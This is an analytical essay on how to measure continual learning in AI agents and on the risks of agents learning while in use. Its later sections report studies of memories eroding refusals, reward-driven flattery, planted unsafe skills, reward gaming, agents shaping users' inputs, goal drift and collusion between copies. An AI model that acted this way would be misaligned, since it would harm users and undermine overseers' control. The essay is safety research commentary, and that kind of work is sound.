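The benchmark covers six domains, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one domain, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews with cryptic table names. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, someone renames the tables and reformats some columns, so part of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

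Stringing together tasks from an ordinary benchmark would not work, because their authors choose them to be independent. Asawa and colleagues accept a sequence only if a model can't do well from general training alone, the tasks share some hidden regularity, and earlier tasks give feedback that helps with later ones. Two or three specialists in each domain check the design. The researchers ran each system five times per domain, potentially in different orders. These are half of the 12 systems they tested:

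| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Full record in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Notepad the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
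| ACE, a playbook of tips | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |

Normalised reward uses GPT-5.4 without experience as the baseline for every system. The two notepad rows show why both columns are necessary. With a notepad, GPT-5.4 earned more reward than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet's score improved by more than twice as much as GPT-5.4's.

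Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than dedicated memory systems. This holds for ACE and for the notepads in the table, but Mem0's gain with GPT-5.4 matched the full record's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with a notepad than with the full record on both measures. The sequences also contain only tens of tasks, and a full record will eventually outgrow any context window.

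Gain can also be misleading, because a bad baseline can make it positive. In the database domain, the system without experience often received no reward, while the system with experience maintained a minimum level of reward. Gain was positive even though the reward of the system with experience did not clearly rise over the sequence.

To see what the systems retained, the researchers also measured gain separately on the first task after each change of conditions, when only older knowledge could help, and on the tasks that followed. ACE and the full-record version of GPT-5.4 showed almost no gain on those first tasks. Most of their improvement came from repeated exposure to the current conditions, and they lost much of it when conditions changed.

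Experience may also help an agent get started without improving its final result. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research projects and separately measures how earlier work affects their starting point, the range of ideas they explore and their final result.

### Remembering an answer or learning a method

An agent can achieve a high gain through simple retrieval. If task 40 repeats the invoice from task 3 with a different customer's name, an agent that finds its old script and changes the name will do better than an agent without memory. That may be useful at work, but it doesn't show that the agent can handle a new kind of invoice.

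The remedy is to control how later tasks relate to earlier ones, as *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) does for coding, online research and language reasoning. In its "compositional" sequences, later tasks need partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For example, a billing agent might first write a function that converts cents to dollars, then one that works out due dates, and later a monthly statement that needs both. "Naive" sequences don't guarantee that earlier work will be reusable.

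Memory designs performed almost the same on the naive sequences but differed more clearly on the compositional ones in how well they took in new experience. On a benchmark of loosely related tasks, all memory systems could therefore appear about equally good because there is little for them to remember.

Shu and colleagues also score agents on a second pass through the same tasks and on held-out tasks. An agent could improve on the second pass through recall alone, but improving on the held-out tasks requires something more general. In the naive and held-out tests, memory often brought only small gains and sometimes made the agent worse. A good compositional score therefore shows only that an agent can reuse earlier work when there is something to reuse, and a firm whose requests have little in common may see no benefit.

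*ContinualSkillBench* has five domains, each with 100 connected subtasks arranged from easy to hard. Working through the subtasks in sequence generally improved performance, though the size of the improvement varied greatly between models and domains. Because the subtasks get harder, an agent's raw success rate could fall throughout the sequence even while it was learning, so learning can be measured only by comparing its results with separate attempts at the same subtasks.

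People also teach agents by commenting on their work, and *MemoryBench* (2025) measures how well systems use those comments. A second language model simulates the user and gives feedback while the system is in use, across several languages, subject areas and task formats. The system should turn this feedback into procedural memory, or knowledge of how to do something, such as always putting the total first. The existing memory systems it tested were far from using feedback effectively or efficiently.

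*MemoryBench* tests whether feedback improves later work, which is more demanding than the tests of recall over long conversations that Asawa and colleagues group it with. Its main weakness is the simulated user, which *MemoryBench* acknowledges may introduce systematic bias. A language model playing the user will explain what was wrong with a summary every time, whereas a busy programmer may close the window without giving any feedback.

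### Second attempts and extra computing

*Continual Learning Exam*, by contrast, uses long professional assignments and real working files. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task is a ladder of five assignments, and the agent must pass each one to reach the next. In one ladder, a chip company uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the later bug fixes that matter to the company, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, gets it through a security review and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments use findings from earlier ones.

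*Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of models and harnesses, always in the same task order. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the agents could carry notes and skills from one task to the next. An agent passed an assignment only if its work met every criterion on a hidden checklist. In Trial 1, each agent could submit its work once per assignment. In Trial 2, an agent that failed was told which category of criteria it had missed and could submit once more.

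| Agent | Assignments passed, Trial 1 | Assignments passed, Trial 2 | Cost, Trial 1 | Cost, Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | $411 | $721 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | $221 | $506 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | $168 | $211 |
| Hermes-Agent with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | $45 | $97 |
| OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | $32 | $48 |

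The best agent completed all five assignments in only 28 of the 120 ladders, even with second attempts. The harness made a large difference. The six models tested with both harnesses passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in Trial 2 with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw.

However, none of these percentages measures learning, because an agent that forgot everything between ladders might still pass many assignments if its model is good at the work. The paper describes the missing control, a run that resets the harness before each task while keeping the model, tasks, feedback and budget the same.

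The difference between the trials doesn't isolate learning, because Trial 2 gave agents feedback, another attempt and more computation all at once. Claude Sonnet 5 used more than twice as many tokens in Trial 2, partly because it got further up the ladders and had more work to do. To measure how much the feedback helped, testers would also need a run in which agents may resubmit without feedback.

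An agent with memory uses computing power to read old records, write notes and condense them. An agent without memory could use that computing power to check its answer or try again. Comparing an agent with the same agent after its memory is wiped controls for the model's ability but not for this extra computation. To account for it, the tester can give both agents the same computing budget or report their scores at several budgets. Spending more does not guarantee a large improvement, since ACE cost more than any other system in Asawa and colleagues' test and gained little.

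Even a rising pass rate within the ladders would be hard to interpret. In Trial 1, Claude Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 95 ladders, the second in 59, the third in 45, the fourth in 30 and the fifth in 24. Counting only the ladders where it reached the assignment in question, its pass rate was 62% on the second and 80% on the fifth. The higher rate may not reflect learning, because the ladders where it reached the fifth assignment are probably the ones that suited it best.

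Grading adds some uncertainty. A language model graded the work and agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual criteria. But an assignment has about 27 criteria on average, so if disagreements were independent, the two would agree on the complete list only about 42% of the time. Errors probably cluster, and one wrong mark doesn't change the result for work that fails for several reasons. A wrong mark could still fail an agent whose work was almost perfect, and the agent would then miss every later assignment on that ladder.

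### Running the agent as people use it

A benchmark can control for all of this and still misrepresent how an agent learns in ordinary use if it runs tasks without breaks. Codex, for instance, saves memories only from idle conversations, so it may never save any if the tester sends each new task immediately. If another agent condenses its notes overnight, the benchmark has to include overnight breaks.

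*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin et al., 2026) describes a system built at Apple to run unmodified agents through weeks of simulated work. It lets the agent schedule events, such as the end of a session, a timed job or a nightly clean-up of its notes, while most benchmarks schedule only their own events, such as the next question. SCLATE also schedules events of its own, and all events share one simulated clock. The clock runs at normal speed while the agent is working and jumps ahead when nothing is happening, so a month of simulated office work takes hours.

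SCLATE can stop an agent, save its files and memory, and restore them for the next session. It runs the grading programs under a separate user account so the agent can't read the answers. To check that the simulation didn't distort results, Jung and colleagues ran 50 scenarios from an existing benchmark repeatedly on both SCLATE and the original software. A run on SCLATE and a run on the original software disagreed about as often as two runs on the same system.

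They then compared ten combinations of harness and memory, each with ten models, on part of *MetaClaw* (2026), which simulates 30 workdays with 346 questions. Each question comes with the result of the previous one as feedback. Four of the models gave these scores in Claude Code:

| Model | No memory | Claude Code's own memory | Mem0 | Hindsight | GBrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 58.7% | 56.7% |
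| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 57.5% | 50.9% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 63.9% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 81.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 49.7% | 69.7% | 69.4% | 66.8% | 74.3% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash without memory scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 with any of the four memory systems. A leaderboard that left out the scores without memory would make Gemini look like a far better learner, although Sonnet gained more from GBrain (18.2 points, compared with 15.6 for Gemini). Across all ten models, Claude Code's own memory added an average of 12.6 points.

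No memory system was best for every model. Mem0 raised Haiku's score by 23.7 points over Claude Code's own memory but made almost no difference to Qwen's. With 346 questions, sampling error would be about 2.6 points even if the questions were independent, which they aren't, so differences of two or three points mean little.

Without memory, Gemini scored 63.9% in Claude Code and 73.4% in Hermes, so the harness itself affects the score. The comparison includes Codex only with its own memory, so these results can't show how much that memory contributes. Measuring what an agent has learned requires a no-memory run with the same model and harness.

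Jung and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, while it worked inside particular harnesses and memory systems. Its accuracy on held-out MetaClaw questions rose by up to 11.8 points, and it wrote fuller notes. Using a memory system is therefore partly a skill that developers can train before release, and a model may do badly with a system only because it is unfamiliar.

### Using a lesson before trusting it

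Prequential scoring can also test individual lessons. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called StepLearn based on this idea. An agent should use a new lesson immediately in case the next step requires it, but a lesson from one mistake may be wrong in other situations. StepLearn therefore has separate rules for using a lesson now and keeping it for later sessions.

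Suppose the billing agent uploads an invoice for 19.99 and gets an error, because the system expects 1999. StepLearn uses a second, smaller model to write down a lesson with three main parts: when it applies (uploading invoices), what to do (enter the amount in cents) and what should happen (the system accepts the upload). It also records what would count against the lesson, such as another error. What happens next has four steps:

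1. The agent can read the lesson from its next action until the end of the session.
2. A copy goes into a list of candidates, which the agent can't see in later sessions.
3. When the agent takes a similar action in a later session, the program fixes the candidate's prediction before the result arrives, then compares the two.
4. If enough later sessions support the lesson, the agent may read it in all future sessions.

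The session that produced the lesson doesn't count as evidence, and each later session counts at most once. If *n* sessions had a clear verdict and *n*⁺ of them supported the lesson, StepLearn accepts it when *n*⁺ ≥ *m* and *n*⁺ ≥ ρ*n*. With *m* = 3 and ρ = 0.75, three supporting sessions out of four would be enough, but three out of five would not. The program keeps checking accepted lessons and can withdraw them.

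Zhao and colleagues tested StepLearn on 155 web-browsing tasks from WebArena-Lite and 134 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. Agents attempted each task five times, and the score is the average over all five attempts. EvoTest, which revises an agent's setup after each attempt, was the strongest competing method.

| Model and tasks | No learning between attempts | EvoTest | StepLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
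| GPT-5-mini, web browsing | 46.5% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, household | 21.6% | 71.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, web browsing | 25.0% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, household | 66.4% | 83.9% | 88.1% |

Writing the lessons took little extra computing. With GPT-5-mini, it made up 5.5% of the cost of the web tasks and 3.7% for the household tasks. Because each task was repeated five times, the agent could have improved simply by remembering it. But in most settings StepLearn was already ahead on first attempts, when the agent had not yet seen the task.

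The trust check shows only whether a candidate lesson's predicted result tends to follow actions of that type. Because the agent can't see the candidate, the check doesn't show whether reading the advice would help. StepLearn matches candidates by setting and type of action, so if the agent uploads 19.99 again and gets another error, that error could count against a correct lesson.

Caution also delays useful learning. A programmer who tells the agent on Monday that amounts are in cents would expect it to know this on Tuesday, without waiting for three more sessions to confirm it. Waiting makes more sense for lessons the agent inferred itself than for facts a responsible person has told it.

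### Tuning on the whole lifetime

Developers can make a test unfair by choosing the agent's settings with knowledge of the entire task sequence. These settings, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Reinforcement learning researchers commonly try many settings over an agent's full lifetime, pick the best, and report its score over the same lifetime. A deployed agent has only one lifetime, so its developers cannot rerun it with better settings.

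*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024) proposes tuning an agent's settings on only the first *k* percent of its experience, then fixing them for the whole run. The researchers tested this with DQN, a standard learning algorithm, on a game in which a paddle catches falling objects. Every 10,000 steps, the program swapped two entries in the agent's observations. The run lasted 10 million steps and included about 1,000 swaps, but the researchers chose the settings using only the first 100,000 steps, which included about 10 swaps.

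The agents did well at first, but their performance collapsed once they ran for longer than the tuning period. None of the three ways of choosing the best settings prevented this. The same thing happened when the agents had to balance a pole on a cart under conditions that never changed, so unexpected change can't be the only cause. In a third test, a simulated four-legged robot had to switch from walking to running halfway through. With settings tuned briefly on walking, the robot did better early on than with the usual defaults, but it then learned almost nothing about running.

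The learning rate may be one reason. In the paddle game, tuning on 1% of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate selected by tuning on all of it. A higher rate makes larger updates, which help an agent learn quickly in a short trial but may make it unstable over a long one. Performance improved as the researchers lengthened the tuning period.

The final version of the work, *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, shows that the usual procedure of tuning over the whole lifetime can hide differences between algorithms. Under that procedure, standard algorithms did as well as those designed for continual learning. When the researchers limited tuning to a fraction of the lifetime, the specialised algorithms did better.

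These experiments used small networks in games and simulations, so they don't show how much tuning distorts scores for language agents with saved notes. But these agents also have many settings to tune, such as how many notes to retrieve, when to condense them and how to word the instructions for writing them. If a developer tries 20 versions on a year of recorded billing work and reports the best score, that score depends on settings chosen using the whole year's results, which won't be available when an agent starts work for a new customer. The developer could instead choose the settings using the first two months, fix them, and score the remaining ten. Those two months should include at least one change, such as a new invoice format, because settings chosen during a period without changes may suit an agent that never has to revise what it knows.

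## Risks of learning from everyday use

Even if a developer tunes its agent fairly, the agent may finish more billing work in December than in January but refuse fewer harmful requests. A score for finished tasks would show only the improvement. Researchers have described five ways this could happen: safety training wears off, the agent learns to please people instead of helping them, it stores a false or planted lesson, its goals change, or a bad lesson spreads between copies. Experiments support the first three. The argument that an agent's goals could change is mostly conceptual, and the evidence on whether bad lessons spread between copies comes from simple games.

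### Safety training that wears off

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting the same weights that store its other abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay argues that if later learning can overwrite an old skill, it can also overwrite safety training, because nothing protects the weights that safety training adjusted.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in models that train themselves. In one such system, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every Absolute-Zero model they tested became less safe, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually in the two models they tested every ten steps over 200 steps of training. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below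 its level before self-training.

Some of these were base models, which normally haven't had much safety training, so they had little safe behaviour to lose. Two other systems are better evidence. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model tuned to follow instructions became less safe after training on model-generated planning tasks. A smaller computer-use agent that practised on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. But these agents learned from practice tasks, not from customers. Nobody appears to have published a similar series of refusal tests for a product that updates its weights from live use.

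An agent with frozen weights can't forget its safety training, but the notes it keeps can lead it to follow that training less often. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent repair ordinary software for three rounds and write down the strategies that worked. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

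Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect across seven models. Their agents saved memories of harmless tasks, then received harmful ones. To check whether the longer prompt was to blame, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. This table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that four of the models carried out:

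| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories matters as well as their length. Most of them describe how to get something done, and hardly any describe when to stop. Retrieving more memories made the agents less safe.

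Part of the increase may come from agents being more able to carry out unsafe tasks, rather than more willing. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memories had turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. On household tasks, the main cause in 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model, was that the memories had corrected the format of the agent's output. Without memories, the agent had tried the task but failed to write a usable command. This change is still dangerous, but it isn't a loss of safety training.

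Saving memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they then completed fewer harmless tasks. A billing agent with many such memories might refuse to send a final demand for payment because it resembles a threat.

A change to the scaffold can also reduce refusals. Shao and colleagues used a program that searches for the workflow with the best coding results. The winning workflow wrote three answers and combined them into one, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. This drop could occur even if the model itself became no more willing to comply. If each answer independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three will be refusals only 4.8% of the time. When at least one answer complies, a combining step that favors the most detailed answer will rarely produce a refusal.

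Other trained habits can wear off too. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use a coding tool for mathematics. They then showed it a growing record of its own attempts at easy problems, which it could usually solve without the tool. After five rounds, one version used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

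The agent was reducing its own reward, although Han and colleagues describe this as a drift towards self-interest. It had carried a habit of avoiding the tool over from easy problems to hard ones. Using the tool lowered the reward by 0.5 units more than reasoning directly did, and a correct answer to a hard problem added 5 units. By the last round, the agent was gaining about 0.2 units per hard problem by using the tool less, but losing about 0.7 because it answered fewer problems correctly.

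Before safety training begins, developers take the precaution of leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which learning in use may also undo. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an agent could learn this material after release. A malicious user could supply it one item at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete dataset submitted for training. This is plausible given what agents can already do, but the post doesn't report a test of it.

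### Learning to please

An agent that learns from approval may do whatever earns approval, even when that harms the user or the firm. Cursor's Composer, for example, exploited its reward by asking unnecessary questions to avoid risky edits. Saved memories can have the same effect without any change to the weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent stores interactions that received good feedback, then retrieves them when a new request has a similar meaning. But the new request may need a different response.

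Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent memories of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the memories favoured reassurance, and the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across seven leading models, agents responded unsafely 71.8% of the time on average, compared with zero when they had no memories. Telling the agents to use the memories only as references reduced the rate to 51.4%.

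The researchers wrote these histories to make the wrong action look successful, so the percentages don't predict how often this would happen in real use. They also simulated a service agent that built up its own history over 100 conversations. Its behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. In the preceding rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. This was a single simulated history, but it shows why there may be no gradual decline to warn of a problem.

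The best-known real case, which involved no continuous learning, is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025. It made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

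OpenAI tested the update and shipped it as a separate release, so continuous learning did not cause the model's flattery. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI had rewarded the model for winning users' approval, then relied partly on users' approval to judge the result. A developer can make this mistake whether it updates its model every five hours or twice a year. Separate releases made the mistake easier to undo, because OpenAI still had the previous version. In a continuous loop, the same reward would keep pushing the model towards flattery until someone noticed.

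### When a small model learns from its users

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning from its users for weeks. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters did 30 shopping tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each night, a program trained a small set of added weights on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. Each morning, the model attempted 50 test tasks that it never trained on. Its score started at about 13 out of 100. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, some spanning a simulated year, and varied mainly how the judge decided what to accept. In the early experiments, the simulated users reacted plainly to the outcome. In later ones, they could also be vague, or polite about failures.

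| What decided which attempts to learn from | Users | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| The user's reaction, sorted without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgment | Plain | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgment, after hearing the user | Plain | 23.1 |
| A separate model that scored the user's reaction | Realistic | 22.5 |
| A separate model that first checked for a clear verdict | Realistic | 45.1 |
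| No learning | Plain | 14.2 |

When the model judged its own work, its average score rose to 55 after one week and fell to 27 after two. In a year-long test, the model that judged itself after hearing from the user peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes for a year finished at 61, so repeated training doesn't necessarily make a model worse, at least on a task this simple.

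Averages obscure a split among the five models trained with a separate judge that scored only reactions. Two did nearly as well as models trained on true outcomes, and the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. Each of those three had learned from between one and three failed attempts after which the user thanked the model warmly and left. Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge.

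With this stricter judge, four of five models scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but only 9 to 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the models trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline. Training a model on only two true successes a day would help to answer this.

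A second benchmark simulated customer service with customers who couldn't see whether the agent had made the right change in the database. They often thanked it sincerely after it failed. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the accepted conversations were failures. Over 30 days, a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from completing 23% of exam tasks to 4%. Interpreting the customers' words better wouldn't have helped, because the customers didn't know the outcome. The programmer who accepts a billing script because it looks right doesn't know whether it works either.

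But the same model also fell from 23% to 13% when it learned from true outcomes. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. It improved on those and got worse at retail and telecom, although the retail change was small enough to be noise. Learning only from success may make a model better at tasks it already does well and worse at other tasks.

Across the 97 two-week shopping lives that learned at least once, models with more failures among their lessons scored lower (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since all the models began at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or below. None of the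 other 13 fell that low.

These models were tiny, their users were simulated, and they learned little in the shop beyond how to complete a purchase. They bought something on 19% of exam tasks before training and 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but their purchases didn't match the requests any better. A larger model that can already complete purchases wouldn't gain or lose as much from one lesson. The warning about customers who can't check the work probably applies more widely, because it depends on what customers can see rather than on model size.

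### False and planted lessons

An agent can learn the wrong lesson because it misunderstood something or because someone wanted it to. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility in agents that save reusable skills, examining whether an unsafe procedure saved from a malicious task could cause harm later, when the user asked for something ordinary.

Each of the 25 tests had a different harmful goal and 21 related tasks. The first 18 tasks alternated between groups of three malicious tasks and groups of three harmless ones, and the agent could update its skills after each group. The last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session that kept only the saved skills, so a harmful result that hadn't occurred without learning probably came from those skills.

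Harm carried over to a new session only if the agent saved an unsafe skill, retrieved it in that session and followed it. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in the new session. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average share of new-session tasks in which agents caused harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

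A few malicious tasks were enough to produce the effect. In two combinations, harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% with three, but only to 41.3% with nine. Some of the harm in these combinations must have come from something other than planted lessons, since it occurred even without malicious tasks.

All the agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, which carried out roughly half of the malicious tasks even before it had saved any skills. A model that refuses such tasks has less opportunity to turn them into skills. Harm also varied with the learning method. In the new session, SkillOpt led to no harm with any of the four agents, while EvoSkill led to harm in 25% to 31% of tasks.

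Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard called SafeEvolve. It checks a skill when the agent saves it, removes steps that look unsafe, and retires skills that later lead to harm. A second version keeps a repaired skill only if it still works on harmless tasks. They compared both with a version that made similar checks for usefulness alone:

| Safeguard | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed in the new session |
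|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve, protecting useful steps | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Checks for usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |

Checking only for usefulness removed more than half of the harm and made the agent much better at its work. Each percentage is based on 150 tasks, so the difference between 4.0% and 8.0% is six tasks. A firm could therefore get much of the protection by checking only that its agent's skills are useful, though six more harmful outcomes may be unacceptable if each one leaks customer data.

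An agent can also save a dangerous procedure when no attacker is involved. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task led the agent to write a tool, and the second was a similar task in which careless use of that tool could create a security problem. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool was vulnerable or because the agent used it without the necessary checks. For example, a billing agent might write a script that works on the firm's own files, then run it a month later on a file from a stranger without checking the file first.

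Agents are also bad at spotting harmful code in tools they adopt from elsewhere. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of the copies. When told to check for safety first, that model rejected 69.0%. Most of its failures therefore came from not checking, which is easier to fix than an inability to recognise harmful code.

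Real memory stores will usually contain both good and bad advice. An agent has less reason to distrust a false note stored among fifty correct ones. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests agents with stores that mix correct and misleading memories, across seven domains and 36 types of risk.

### Goals that change

The first three mechanisms change what an agent does without necessarily changing what it is trying to achieve. The LessWrong post argues that continual learning could also change an agent's goals. One route is through what the agent learns at work:

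1. Before release, a developer can choose training tasks carefully and remove those that teach bad conduct.
2. After release, an agent learns from whatever work it gets, and some jobs reward bad conduct.
3. What a model learns from narrow tasks can affect its behaviour in other situations.
4. A released agent may therefore acquire tendencies that nobody chose.

The second premise is plausible because it is true of people. The post's examples are workers who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time, and salespeople who get better at manipulation. The third premise has experimental support. Researchers have found that models trained on insecure code can behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. But as Shao and colleagues point out, those researchers deliberately selected insecure examples. A billing agent would learn from a mixture of good, bad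 and irrelevant work, and nobody knows how much of it would have to be bad to cause the same effect.

An agent may also learn to change the people it works for. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike described this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). A news recommender can get more clicks by predicting its readers' tastes better or by making their tastes easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. The incentive to cause it is hidden if the developer didn't intend the system to gain from that change.

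One way to discourage this is to make a system consider only its immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues tested whether that is enough by giving learners two actions, one of which always earned more immediately but reduced the next reward. A learner that considered only its immediate reward should always choose that action. They then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the least successful learners with copies of the most successful. Some learners began choosing the other action, because the outer loop favoured those that did well over a longer period. Moving learners between environments prevented this, since they no longer benefited from changes they had made to their surroundings.

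A company that compares several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best monthly figures runs a similar outer loop. Suppose one version of the billing agent makes difficult requests so tedious that programmers stop sending them. Its success rate rises, so the company keeps it. The experiments used toy environments, so they show that the incentive can appear but not that commercial agents have acted on it.

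The post's other route to changed goals is reflection:

1. Agents do better at long tasks if they reflect on their plans and subgoals.
2. Reflection on subgoals will sometimes extend to an agent's highest goals.
3. A continual learner can save its conclusions, so they affect later work.
4. Reflection tends to replace a collection of values with simpler and broader ones, which people may not share.

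The post calls this last step value systematization. Its standard example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions, notices that many of them concern welfare, and concludes that maximising welfare is all that matters. This may lead the person to treat animals more kindly, or to adopt an extreme view that almost everyone would find horrifying.

Premise 1 is reasonable, and Premise 3 is true of any agent that keeps notes. Premise 2 is much less certain, and the post acknowledges that several researchers disagree with it. An agent can ask whether it should run the tests before sending an invoice without asking whether invoices matter. According to the post, an agent might question its goals if they conflict, if it faces a case for which people have no clear preferences, or if its picture of the world changes so much that an old goal no longer makes sense. Developers may also ask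 for reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse those values after careful reflection.

Conflicting goals are the most ordinary of these cases. Suppose the billing agent must be honest with customers and also get invoices paid quickly. After several difficult cases, it might write itself a note to put payment first. This would change its priorities in practice without giving it anything close to a new theory of value. But the note might have little effect, because the agent interprets it using weights that still incline it towards honesty.

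Premise 4 relies mostly on an analogy with philosophers. Most people reflect on their values at some point without reducing them to one principle, and the post says that systematization could lead to several different moral theories. It offers no experiment in which an agent reflects, saves a conclusion and then pursues a different goal for weeks, though this could be tested with current agents. The post also expresses cautious optimism about character training, which tries to give a model stable values. A developer could repeat this training after each batch of learning.

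A reader of the post raised another risk, wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward instead of earning it. The reply was that this could also happen during ordinary training, and that a continual learner need not have access to its reward. Still, learning during use gives an agent more time to discover how its reward works.

### Lessons that spread between copies

When one copy of an agent learns a bad habit, every copy that shares its folder of notes or weight update receives it automatically, whereas an employee's colleagues may not pick up a bad habit. The LessWrong post treats several Claude Code subagents sharing one CLAUDE.md file as an early example. It predicts more sharing because it would be wasteful for each copy to learn everything separately.

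The post relies on an argument by the researcher Alex Mallen. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that value on, because future copies with the same aim would help it. Most values give an agent no particular reason to pass them on, so values like this one may spread more easily than others, even if they start out rare. This is a sound point about selection, but it assumes that some copy develops such a value and can write to something other copies will read. Some products already meet the second condition. There is little evidence for the first, although the post mentions chatbot personas that persuaded users to publish text online that would recreate them in other conversations.

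Han and colleagues tested how behaviour spreads in a game with eight agents. In each of three rounds, every agent decided whether to collude. If enough did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. Agents could see what the others had done and earned in earlier rounds.

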